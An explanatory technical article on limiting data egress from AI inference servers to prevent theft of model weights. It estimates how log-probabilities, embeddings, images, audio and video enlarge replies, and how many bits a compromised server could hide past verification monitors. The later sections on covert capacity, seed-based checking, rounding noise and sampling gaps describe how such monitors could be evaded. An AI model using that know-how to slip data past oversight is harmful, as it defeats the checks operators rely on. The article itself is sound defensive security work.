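# Log-probabilities, Embeddings, Media and Batch Jobs in AI APIs: What They Do to Limits on Server Output

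## Why would a defender limit what an AI server sends back?

Egress limiting caps how much data may leave the computers holding an AI model in a given time, to stop an intruder from copying the model's weights. The weights are numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them, the model's design and suitable hardware can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy institute RAND, put the storage needed for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in the terabytes. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief could run it without the owner's restrictions and monitoring.

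A company could lock such a file away if it did not constantly need it to answer customers. The machines that answer must hold the weights and also send data out. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a paper on detecting theft through a model's answers, notes that checking can narrow this channel but cannot remove it, because any server that runs a model has to produce responses. A cap on output leaves the channel open but limits how much data can leave through it.

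### From prompt to reply

A customer's program sends a prompt to the company's API (application programming interface), the address and format through which other software calls the model. An API server logs the request and passes it to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights and computes answers. Software on that server splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English.

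The inference server first reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass through the weights, and then writes the reply one token at a time. As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe it, each new token takes two steps. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

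p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top-scoring token. The software then uses a pseudorandom number to draw one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the model produces a stop symbol or the reply reaches its length limit. The text then goes back through the API server to the customer.

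The server sends out very little of what it computes. One widely used OpenAI vocabulary has 100,277 entries, so each round produces about a hundred thousand logits, but the customer receives only the one token chosen. That token takes at most 17 bits to encode, or about four bytes as plain text. A 500-token reply is therefore about two kilobytes, and a one-terabyte weight file is about half a billion times larger.

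Many APIs can return more than the chosen text. A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of one of the probabilities above. APIs that offer logprobs usually return them for the K most likely tokens at each position. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Customers use embeddings for search and comparison. Some models return images, audio or video. A batch job is a set of many requests that a customer submits together. The customer collects the results later, usually as one file.

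### The arithmetic of a cap

Limiting a server's output limits how much an adversary can steal. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The defender does not have to identify the adversary or understand the attack. A cap does not protect most secrets, because a dissident's emails or a company's source code are small enough to be sent out under any practical limit. Model weights are unusual in being both valuable and enormous.

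Let W be the size of the weights in bytes and C the egress cap, the number of bytes that may leave the servers each day. The operator sets aside most of C for answers to customers, and that part is the output budget. Let f be the share of C that a thief can fill with stolen weights. Copying the whole file then takes

days = W / (C · f)

With W = 1 TB, C = 1 TB a day and f = 1, the theft takes one day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the same example (they write the traffic as "1000Gb", which must mean gigabytes for their answer of one day to be correct).

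All three inputs are rough public estimates, because the companies publish neither the sizes of their leading models nor their traffic. For W, Ryan Greenblatt supposed that GPT-4 would take about a terabyte when compressed, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. For C, he quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the company generated around 100 billion words a day. That is about 530 GB, at four tokens per three words and four bytes per token. The figure covers all of OpenAI's models together and is now old, so a terabyte a day is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a large text service of that time.

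Setting f to 1 is the worst case, in which every outgoing byte carries stolen weights and no customer gets an answer. A real thief would have to use a much smaller f. Greenblatt argues that an intruder would struggle to fake a huge volume of customer traffic for long, and would have to tamper with replies to real users, who notice strange or poor answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a detector on an open model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and estimate that it would hold f below 0.5 per cent, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

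W, on the other hand, should be reduced, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, so a thief can leave much of the file behind. Many models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the work among separate groups of weights. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, and it advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file in memory. Half of the table's rows apply that reduction to a one-terabyte model.

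| Effective size of weights | Cap per day | Share usable by thief | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 1 day |
| 0.1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 2.4 hours |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 200 days |
| 0.1 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 20 days |
| 1 TB | 10 GB | 100% | 100 days |
| 0.1 TB | 10 GB | 0.5% | about 5½ years |

How much time a defender needs depends on how they will use it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that last days or weeks and give an incident team time to step in, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. In their example of a fast leak, 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. A limit on each server would do little against that, so the cap has to apply to the total data that crosses the boundary.

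A defender can also choose the delay first and calculate the cap from it. To delay a thief who controls every outgoing byte by a year, a one-terabyte model needs a cap of 2.7 GB a day, enough for about 1.4 million replies of 500 tokens. OpenAI's text output, by Altman's figure, was about 200 times that cap. So a mass-market service that sends uncompressed text can't guarantee a year's delay at f = 1, at least for a model of that size. The defender would need a bigger model, less traffic or compressed text, or would have to settle for limiting f by detection.

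### Proposals, and one company's practice

Greenblatt's proposal considers a model's total output over its lifetime rather than its output in a single day. If that total is smaller than the model's weights, a thief can never extract all of them through the model's answers. Whether the total stays that small depends on the ratio of generated tokens to parameters, and he argues on economic grounds that this ratio is modest for a company's best model. A developer that expected its model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on would have done better to spend more on training a stronger model. Lifetime output should therefore exceed training data by no more than a factor of ten or a hundred, and might be smaller than the training data. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule for splitting a training budget between model size and data, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.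 He concludes that the numbers of output tokens and parameters may be roughly similar.

The ratio of output tokens to parameters can vary widely. Output equal to the training data means 20 tokens per parameter, and output a hundred times larger means 2,000. Greenblatt calls this ratio the main source of uncertainty in the proposal. He also concedes that it looks much worse for cheap models, which generate far more tokens than they have parameters, so the argument fits a company's largest model best.

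As an illustration, he imagined in 2024 a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. If the operator could compress them to a tenth of a bit each, which he calls optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At four bytes a token, they would take up 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the weights.

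Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that such a scheme could relatively cheaply ensure that nobody extracts the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compressing output and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He cautioned that he is not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the idea. Even if the cap worked, an intruder could run the model inside the data centre without monitoring, compress the weights before sending them, or carry them out on a storage device. He still thought that forcing an attacker to break in physically would be a large gain.

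One attraction of the scheme is that it is simple to enforce, because a device can count the bytes on a cable without interpreting them. Greenblatt suggests putting several independent counters on the same fibre and using cables that are physically incapable of a high upload rate. RAND also includes "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" in its security benchmark. The benchmark's levels range from Security Level 1, which should stop amateurs, to Security Level 5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The output limits appear at Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state institutions. At that level RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points.

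RAND also gives numbers, but for staff. At Security Level 3, it would let them run arbitrary code next to the weights if total output stayed below, for instance, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. One of its examples is a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour, which would take about 285 years to output a terabyte. Another is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. This quota is looser than it looks, because 50 colluding or compromised accounts could remove a terabyte in 20 months, and the discounted tenth of a terabyte in two. For customers, RAND suggests an interface at the same level that accepts text and returns only tokens or logits, and its monitoring list includes alarms for large amounts of non-text output.

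RAND interviewed 32 experts and records a "heated debate" among them over limiting output from systems with access to the weights. Some called such limits an incredibly useful tool that a company could adopt without much harm to legitimate use. Others said the limits do not work and would severely damage legitimate use. RAND does not break down their reasons, but the ratio that worried Greenblatt would explain a good part of the split. An expert who pictures a huge model with moderate traffic and one who pictures a small model with heavy traffic will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

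Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put a version of this into practice. In May 2025 it announced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, among more than 100 security controls that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the others as established practice and this one as "a more unique, experimental control". The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic from the environments where model weights are kept, and security systems can block a flow when unusual bandwidth suggests theft. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, but expected rates to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems. The announcement therefore describes a goal more than a finished defense. The security standard Anthropic was meeting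 also does not cover the most capable state attackers. A more immediate benefit was that setting limits required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Anthropic staff have since co-written both Rinberg papers. The 2026 paper calls egress limiting a promising defence, but says that strict limits can harm legitimate users and gives this as a reason to compress text.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) has the most demanding version. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. The draft places weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection, and requires hardware that physically limits the flow out of each enclave. The limit should hold even if every other safeguard fails and nobody notices the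 attack. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves operators to derive the limit from the size of the model and the threat they expect.

The draft applies only partly to a public API. Its network contains no publicly accessible systems, and its main use case is a laboratory whose models do research internally, so it is not designed around customer traffic. The cap also requires protected models to be "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary"; otherwise, the operator needs other controls. The draft suggests ways to keep outputs small, such as removing a model's reasoning text before the answer leaves.

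### The thief in the server and the customer at the keyboard

The adversary discussed so far already controls the inference server. He has the model's weights and needs only a way to get them out, so he hides pieces of them in outgoing replies, which an accomplice posing as a customer collects. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. A compromised server's covert capacity is the number of bits it could hide in normal-looking answers without anyone noticing. The size of an answer matters to this adversary because a longer answer can hide more data, whatever its subject.

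A customer who only sends queries is a different adversary, with no access to the company's internal systems or to the weights. His attack is model extraction, which means using a model's answers to learn its parameters or copy its behaviour. The most common form is distillation, in which he trains his own model on the outputs of the one he wants to imitate. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. RAND recommends limiting the number of requests per credential and blocking queries that look like distillation.

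This customer is fitting a new model, not reassembling the old file, so he never needs W bytes and the formula W / (C · f) does not apply to him. He needs answers that reveal a lot about the model, and a short answer can reveal more than a long one. The defences therefore differ. Rinberg and colleagues' verification scheme checks that replies came from honest sampling, and they state that it gives no protection where a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A customer who receives only honest answers would pass every such check.

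An output cap protects against an attacker inside the server who is trying to copy the model's weights, because the weights file is huge and the answers are small. The estimates behind the cap are based on text, such as a two-kilobyte reply, a 100,000-token book, or a hundred billion words a day. An API that also returns log-probabilities, embeddings, images, audio, video or large batch files sends larger answers. Its operator must then either withdraw the feature or raise the cap, and doubling the cap halves the time needed to copy the weights.

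## How many bytes does each feature add to a reply?

A 500-token text reply takes 2 KB, and richer features add from a few kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes. The size of the payload is the number of values the server returns multiplied by the bytes each one needs. The API then wraps the payload in labels, punctuation and encodings so that the customer's software can read it, and this packaging is sometimes many times larger than the payload. The table lists payload and packaging separately because an operator can compress the packaging, or add it on another machine, without removing any of the data the customer receives.

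The last column concerns speed. A server can send genuine results only as fast as its accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that run the model, produce them. Companies sell tokens, images and seconds of video, and their price lists don't give the chip time each takes, so the column uses round, assumed speeds. It assumes that one accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second in total across all the requests it handles at once, reads text ten times faster than that, and makes one second of speech or video per second. Each entry is proportional to chip speed, so a chip twice as fast would double it.

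| Feature, with assumptions | Payload | As the API sends it | Number needed to reach 1 TB | Payload per accelerator-second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: 500 tokens, 4 bytes each | 2 KB | 2.3 KB whole, about 100 KB streamed | 500 million | 4 KB |
| Top-20 logprobs for 500 tokens, 7 bytes an entry | 70 KB | about 650 KB | 14 million | 140 KB |
| Full logits for 500 tokens: vocabulary of 200,000, 2 bytes each | 200 MB | about 6 GB | 5,000 | 400 MB |
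| Embedding of a 500-token text: 3,072 numbers, 4 bytes each | 12 KB | 16 KB in base64, about 37 KB as decimals | 81 million | 250 KB |
| Colour image, 1024×1024, uncompressed, made from 4,160 image tokens | 3.1 MB | up to 4.2 MB | 318,000 | 760 KB |
| One minute of uncompressed speech: 24,000 samples a second, 2 bytes each | 2.9 MB | 3.8 MB | 347,000 | 48 KB |
| Ten seconds of compressed 720p video | about 4 MB | 5.3 MB | 250,000 | 400 KB |

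The fourth column counts payload only. Where a row describes an extra, such as logprobs, the text of the answer comes on top.

### Log-probabilities and full logits

A logprob entry has to identify a token and give its value. Eighteen bits are enough to tell 200,000 tokens apart, which rounds up to three bytes, and an ordinary single-precision number takes four. For a reply of N tokens with K alternatives at each position,

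top-K payload = N × K × 7 bytes

With N = 500 and K = 20 this comes to 70 KB, or 35 times the text.

The usual maximum is 20 top log-probabilities per output token. pub.dev's *topLogprobs property*, the reference page of a third-party client library, gives OpenAI's range as 0 to 20, and LangChain, another such library, gives 1 to 20 for Google's models. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) described a maximum of five, which would have produced a payload of 17.5 KB, so the largest payload from this feature has since quadrupled.

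Operators who run their own models can return many more log-probabilities. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, can return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position when a setting is –1. The default limit is 20, and an operator can raise it as far as the vocabulary size, according to an apparently automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* vLLM also always returns the value for the token it chose, so a request for 20 can produce 21 entries.

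Full logits need no token identifiers, because a number's place in the list shows which token it belongs to. The values also survive rounding to two bytes. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

full payload = N × V × 2 bytes

which is 400 KB for each four-byte token of text and 200 MB for the reply. The 100,277-entry vocabulary mentioned earlier would halve both figures. The compact format has an odd consequence: once a customer wants more than about 57,000 of the 200,000 values, sending all of them takes less space than sending the top ones with their identifiers. Full log-probabilities, which are what vLLM returns, take the same space as full logits.

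These formulas cover only the scores for the answer, but vLLM can score the prompt too, so the reply also grows with the length of the prompt. A 10,000-token document with a one-token answer produces 10,000 scored positions, or 1.4 MB at K = 20 and 4 GB with the whole vocabulary. vLLM can also write several alternative answers to the same prompt, with a default maximum of 16,384. That many 500-token answers would make 33 MB of text, 1.1 GB of top-20 logprobs or 3.3 TB of full logits, all from a single request. Such defaults suit people who run models for themselves and have no reason to withhold outputs, but a company guarding its weights would have to lower them.

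### Embeddings

The size of an embedding does not depend on the length of the text it represents. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers by default, according to LangChain, which take up 12,288 bytes at four bytes each. In vLLM, the number of values depends on the model's hidden dimension, the width of its internal representations, so a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would return 16 KB.

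OpenAI's API lets customers reduce the number of dimensions in embeddings from text-embedding-3 and later models, and an embedding of 256 numbers would take only 1 KB. But the API accepts up to 2,048 texts in one request, and a reply with full-length embeddings for all of them comes to 25 MB.

OpenAI's *Embeddings* also sets a limit of 300,000 input tokens per request, which still allows a large output. A customer who uses both limits in full sends 2,048 texts of about 146 tokens each, or roughly 1.2 MB, and receives 21 times as many bytes. The ratio is higher for shorter texts. A list of 2,048 single words takes about 11 KB to send and still returns 25 MB. With chat models, the input is usually larger than the output, since customers often paste in long documents and ask for short answers.

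### Images, speech and video

An uncompressed colour image needs one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, so its size in bytes is width × height × 3. A 1024×1024 image is therefore 3.1 MB. OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends that size, among others, for its current image models, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Flare. The API also accepts custom sizes from 655,360 to 8,294,400 pixels with no edge longer than 3,840 pixels, although OpenAI treats anything above 2560×1440 as experimental. Uncompressed, these images take 2 MB to 25 MB, or up to 33 MB with a transparent background, which needs a fourth byte per pixel.

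Customers download less than the 3.1 MB in the table because image files are compressed. OpenAI's default format is PNG, which keeps every pixel exactly. PNG shrinks a chart with large areas of flat colour to a small fraction of its raw size, but it shrinks a grainy photograph much less. Customers can choose JPEG or WebP instead and set the compression level from 0 to 100 per cent. The 3.1 MB is therefore close to an upper limit, and the true average depends on what people ask for.

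One request can also return several images. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one API, lists a maximum of ten for an earlier image model. Ten images of the largest current size would hold 249 MB of raw pixels. Customers can ask OpenAI for partial images while the model generates a picture, and each of those is another file.

The size of a spoken reply is easier to predict. At 24,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a minute of audio takes 2.9 MB. Five hundred tokens of text are about 375 words, which take two and a half minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. The spoken version therefore takes 7.2 MB, about 3,600 times as much as the written one. OpenAI's *Chat* shows that the audio object also contains a transcript, so the customer receives the text as well. The customer chooses the audio format in OpenAI's chat API, and a compressed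 format that used 64 kilobits a second, for example, would reduce a minute to 480 KB.

Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends Gemini Omni Flash as the default model for generating video. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* lists clips of 3 to 10 seconds, at 24 frames a second and resolutions from 360p to 4K. Without compression, a ten-second clip would take 664 MB at the default resolution of 720p (1280×720 pixels per frame) and 6 GB at 4K.

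Google publishes no bit rate for these clips, but it recommends a separate download link for videos larger than 4 MB, a threshold it equates with resolutions above 720p. A ten-second 720p clip should therefore be about 4 MB or less, which means at most 3.2 megabits a second and a file some 166 times smaller than the raw frames. This estimate is inferred from a rule of thumb, and busy scenes may well exceed it. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels, so at the same ratio a 4K clip would take 36 MB. Google makes its 1080p and 4K versions by upscaling, so much of their extra size is added after the original video is generated.

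Editing or extending a video can push a customer's total well above one clip. Google's model supports editing by conversation and produces a whole new video each turn, so someone who asks for nine changes downloads ten clips. Customers can also extend a clip by up to 10 seconds at a time, to a total of 40 seconds, which would take 16 MB at the same bit rate. The compression setting can make a larger difference than either. Google Cloud's video API has a "lossless" option that produces larger files than the default "optimized" one. A lossless file shouldn't be much larger than the raw frames, but at 720p it could still be more than a hundred times the size of an optimized file.

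Most of these media come from separately named models. A developer who asks OpenAI's flagship model for a picture in conversation also specifies an image model, which the flagship calls as a tool, so the machines that hold the flagship's weights may never handle the pixels. Logprobs and logits, however, come from the same model that writes the text.

### Packaging

Most AI APIs reply in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. In OpenAI's sample reply to a request to say hello, the answer is 34 characters long. The labels, identifier, timestamp, model name and token counts around it add about 300 bytes, even with the spaces removed. This extra text stays nearly the same size for longer answers, so it adds only about 15 per cent to a 500-token answer.

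Streaming adds bytes because the server sends the answer as a series of small events while the model writes it. Each event is a JSON object with its own identifier, timestamp and other fields, and takes roughly 200 bytes. If each event carries a single token, the JSON is about 50 times larger than the text, and a 2 KB answer becomes 100 KB. A streamed answer can therefore be larger than the bare payload of top-20 logprobs. Putting several tokens in each event would cut the overhead in proportion.

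OpenAI adds random characters to its streaming events by default. Someone watching an encrypted connection cannot read the words but can measure the size of each message, and the padding hinders some attacks that rely on those sizes by making them more uniform. Customers who trust their network can turn the padding off to save bandwidth. Like the encrypted fields that some APIs return, the padding complicates an egress cap because it does not compress well and a monitor cannot check it against anything the model wrote.

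Labels add the most overhead to logprobs. Each entry in OpenAI's format gives the token as text and its log-probability as a decimal number. It also lists the token's bytes as integers, according to the reference for OpenAI's Ruby library on RubyDoc.info. An entry for a four-letter token takes about 60 characters, though seven bytes would be enough. With twenty alternatives plus the chosen token at each of 500 positions, the payload grows from 70 KB to about 650 KB. Full logits in the same format would grow from 200 MB to 6 GB.

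JSON can hold only text, so binary data such as pictures and sound is usually sent in base64, which writes every three bytes as four printable characters and so adds a third. A 3.1 MB image becomes 4.2 MB. OpenAI's image models always reply this way, since OpenAI does not support links for them. For embeddings, customers can choose between base64 and decimal numbers, which are the default. Decimals take about 12 characters each, so the 12 KB vector grows to 37 KB, compared with 16 KB in base64. Using base64 instead would cut the traffic by more than half without changing the values.

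Video can avoid base64 because Google lets the customer download the finished file from a link. The clip still travels from the inference server to Google's file storage, and from there to the customer. Google notes that requesting a past result returns the video as inline base64, even if the customer originally chose a link. If the customer gets the clip both ways, a byte counter on Google's internet connection would record it twice, while a counter between the inference servers and the storage could record it once.

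Whether packaging counts toward a cap depends on where the bytes are counted. If the inference server sent only token numbers and raw values, and the API server added the labels and the base64 encoding, a cap on the inference servers would count only the bytes in the table's payload column. Ordinary compression in transit would achieve part of the same saving, since it shrinks labels that repeat hundreds of times to almost nothing and removes most of the extra third that base64 adds.

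### Bytes per second of accelerator time

The bytes a chip can legitimately produce each second equal the bytes per token multiplied by the tokens per second. At four bytes per token and 1,000 tokens a second, a chip generating text produces 4 KB a second and would need almost eight years to write a terabyte. It would need about 83 days with top-20 logprobs and 42 minutes with full logits.

Full logits produce 400 MB per accelerator-second, about 500 times the next entry in the table, and no plausible error in the speeds would close that gap. The other rich features all lie between 48 KB and 760 KB, close enough that a different guess about speed would reorder them. Video generation, for instance, may need many accelerator-seconds for each second of footage, which would drop its entry far below the table's 400 KB.

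For images, the uncertainty can be wide even within one company's products. OpenAI's older models built a 1024×1024 image from 272 tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high quality. At 1,000 tokens a second, the low-quality image takes about a quarter of a second, and the rate is 11.6 MB per accelerator-second, against 760 KB for a high-quality image with the same number of pixels. A square image from GPT Image 2 costs $0.006 at low quality and $0.211 at high quality, so if price roughly follows computing, the low setting yields some 35 times as many pixels for each unit of work. The partial images are billed at only 100 tokens each, so a full-size one would come to 31 MB per accelerator-second, though a billing rule is weak evidence of what the chip does.

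OpenAI also warns that complex image prompts may take up to two minutes. This is the customer's waiting time, which does not convert into accelerator time because several chips may work on one picture and one chip may work on several. If a single chip did spend the whole two minutes on one 1024×1024 image, the rate would fall to 26 KB a second.

Features that return numbers about the *input* can produce data faster than features that depend on generating text. With vLLM's prompt logprobs, a chip that processed 10,000 input tokens a second would produce 1.4 MB a second at K = 20, ten times the rate for a written reply, and 4 GB a second with the full vocabulary. Embedding very short texts can also produce data quickly. At 10,000 one-token texts a second, the vectors would total 123 MB a second, although handling so many separate inputs would slow a real server well before that point.

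At these rates, the data format becomes a bottleneck. Full logits at 400 MB a second would need a connection of 3.2 gigabits a second for each accelerator, which data-centre networks can carry. The same values in labelled JSON would need 96 gigabits a second. The format also matters inside the server. vLLM offers a flat layout for logprobs because the ordinary layout, which creates a separate object for every entry, makes the program spend far more time cleaning up memory.

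These rates limit how much traffic looks normal, not how much a thief who controls the server can send. He can copy weights from memory and send them as fast as the cable allows, without generating anything. A chip that generates 1,000 tokens in a second needs to send only about 4 KB of text, so a monitor that compares outgoing bytes with the work the chip has done can flag anything far above that. If the operator offers full logits to every customer, the same chip could legitimately send 400 MB in that second.

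## How much of the extra output could hide stolen data?

A large answer does not necessarily give a thief much room. If a trusted machine could work out in advance exactly what the server ought to send, any alteration would show, and even a feature-length film would hide nothing. Covert capacity depends on how many different answers a checker would have to accept as honest. If there are N of them, then sending one and not another conveys at most

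capacity = log₂ N bits

A reply with only one acceptable form can hide no data, and a reply with 1,024 acceptable forms can hide at most ten bits, whatever its length. Rinberg and colleagues start from a more general limit, which is that no scheme for hiding data can carry more information than the entropy of the messages it hides in, meaning their unpredictability in bits.

Legitimate responses to the same request vary because models choose their words partly at random, chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a request for a picture or a recording has many good responses. A thief could hide data in whatever variation the checker can't predict. A checker with a copy of the model and a record of the random choices can predict far more of the output than a gateway that can only inspect the traffic.

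### Sampled text

Someone who sees only the finished text has to accept almost any fluent answer. But a starting number called the seed determines all the pseudorandom numbers used in sampling, so if the operator records it, a trusted machine can repeat the choices. Rinberg and colleagues based their check on this in a study first published in 2025 and revised in March 2026.

In this scheme, the API server logs each prompt and reply together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code. An isolated verification server picks logged replies at random and runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the reply in a single pass. The pass gives the logits at every position, and the verification server applies the recorded seed to them to work out which token an honest server would have drawn. It judges each token given the tokens that the customer actually received before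 it, so one harmless difference early in a reply does not affect the comparison for the rest. Reading finished text also uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing it.

The two machines do not always choose the same token, even when neither has been tampered with. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its design and on which other customers' requests are in the same batch. These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied for selection. In the study, this happened at about 2 per cent of positions.

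The verification server therefore accepts a small set of tokens, A_t, at each position t. The most that a reply can hide is

Σ_t log₂ |A_t| bits

and a position with one acceptable token adds nothing to the sum. To decide what is acceptable, the software estimates how likely an honest server would have been to draw the token, given ordinary rounding noise. Tokens above a threshold count as safe. The software labels an unlikely token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before sampling, and "dangerous" if it was not. With a cut-off of eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits, whereas a token that escaped all checks could carry about 16.

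Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, generating up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit of 0.5 per cent and the 200-fold slowdown described earlier come from the 30-billion-parameter model. The percentage is a share of the most hidden data that unchecked replies could carry. If that maximum is 16 bits per token, the limit is about 0.08 bits per token. A 500-token reply, which is about two kilobytes of text, could then hide 40 bits, or five bytes. Sending out a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 100 trillion tokens.

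This is an upper limit because it assumes that the thief's accomplice outside has the seed and an exact copy of the model's probabilities for the prompt. Rinberg and colleagues also derive a tighter limit for an accomplice without the seed, if the server has little time to search through alternative replies. If 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token, or ten bits per reply. They describe this as a simplification, since a thief might find prompts that leave more positions open.

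The study is inconsistent about how often the check flags honest tokens. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. No table settles the matter, but the graphs plot the rate in per cent, so one in 10,000 seems more likely. The rate applies to each token, so at one in 100, an honest 500-token reply would contain five flagged tokens on average, and almost every such reply would contain at least one. At one in 10,000, only about one reply in 20 would contain a flagged token.

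Individual flags are therefore weak evidence, so an operator has to decide how to combine them. The method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* combines evidence from many responses while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a preset level, however long the monitoring lasts.

The operator can check a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If a thief had altered 1 per cent of replies, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered reply, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. This works only if the thief cannot predict which replies the operator will check, the logs are complete, the verification server is uncompromised, and the thief cannot influence the source of the seeds.

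A large commercial service may be noisier than the laboratory set-up. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the replies into a tree, in which each point is an opening shared by one or more replies. About 95 per cent of the points led to a single next token, 5 per cent led to two, and 0.2 per cent led to more. In the same test on their own machines with an 8-billion-parameter model, only 0.2 per cent of the points led to more than one token. A single prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that operators should measure the noise on their own service before relying on the 0.5 per cent figure. The main tests also leave out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In this method, a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

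### Log-probabilities and embeddings

Logprobs and embeddings involve no random draw, so the model and the input text determine every value, apart from rounding. A checker that has the model can recompute them. A gateway without the model can confirm that the logprobs are in descending order and that the probabilities add up to no more than one, but it cannot tell whether the sixth digit of a number is correct.

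That digit matters because an API typically sends more digits than two honest machines would agree on. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the logprobs for the first token of the reply. Each token's logprob varied around a stable average. They use that average to detect when a provider has changed its model, and in their experiments the method could detect a single step of further training. But it tests for a shift in the average, not whether individual values have been altered, and the scatter around the average leaves room to hide data.

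In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied the scatter by running four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, placing each test question in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. The scatter was similar across models. It was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1.

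Rounding can noticeably change the logprobs of unlikely tokens even when it barely changes their probabilities. If rounding shifts one token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, in line with the pattern that Fu and colleagues found. The token's logprob changes by about (1 − p)δ, which is tiny only when p is near 1. Most entries in a top-20 list belong to unlikely tokens, so a checker would have to allow the full δ for most of them.

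None of these studies converts the noise into a number of hidden bits, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose an honest server and a checker agree on each logprob to within 0.001. For a logprob around –3, the usual four-byte format distinguishes about 8,000 values within that margin, so each logprob could carry about 13 bits that the checker cannot verify. Top-20 logprobs for a 500-token reply contain 10,000 values, which together could hide about 16 KB. Without logprobs, the reply could hide only about five bytes. Logprobs therefore increase the reply's payload by a factor of 35, but they increase the amount of data it could hide by a factor of more than 3,000.

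Rounding removes nearly all of this. If a trusted machine rounds each logprob to one decimal place, the server and the checker can disagree only when the value lies within 0.001 of a rounding boundary. Only 2 per cent of values are that close, and each can carry at most one bit, so the 10,000 logprobs could hide 200 bits, or 25 bytes. The table applies the same reasoning to the other numerical outputs, on the assumption that embeddings have the same proportion of unreliable digits as logprobs.

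| Output | Payload | Most it could hide, as sent | Most it could hide, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 500 tokens | 2 KB | 5 bytes | does not apply |
| Top-20 logprobs for 500 tokens | 70 KB | 16 KB | 25 bytes |
| Full logits for 500 tokens | 200 MB | 3 MB | 250 KB |
| Embedding of 3,072 numbers | 12 KB | 5 KB | 8 bytes |

The figures in the last two columns assume a checker that recomputes the values. Without one, rounding helps much less. A logprob between 0 and –25 with one decimal place still has 250 possible values, or about eight bits, so the 10,000 logprobs could hide up to 10 KB. Full logits are a problem even with both rounding and a checker, because they contain 100 million values per reply. Their two-byte format already rounds them coarsely, which is why the "as sent" figure is a small share of the payload. A checker could probably tighten the limit, because all the logits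 at one position derive from a much shorter internal vector.

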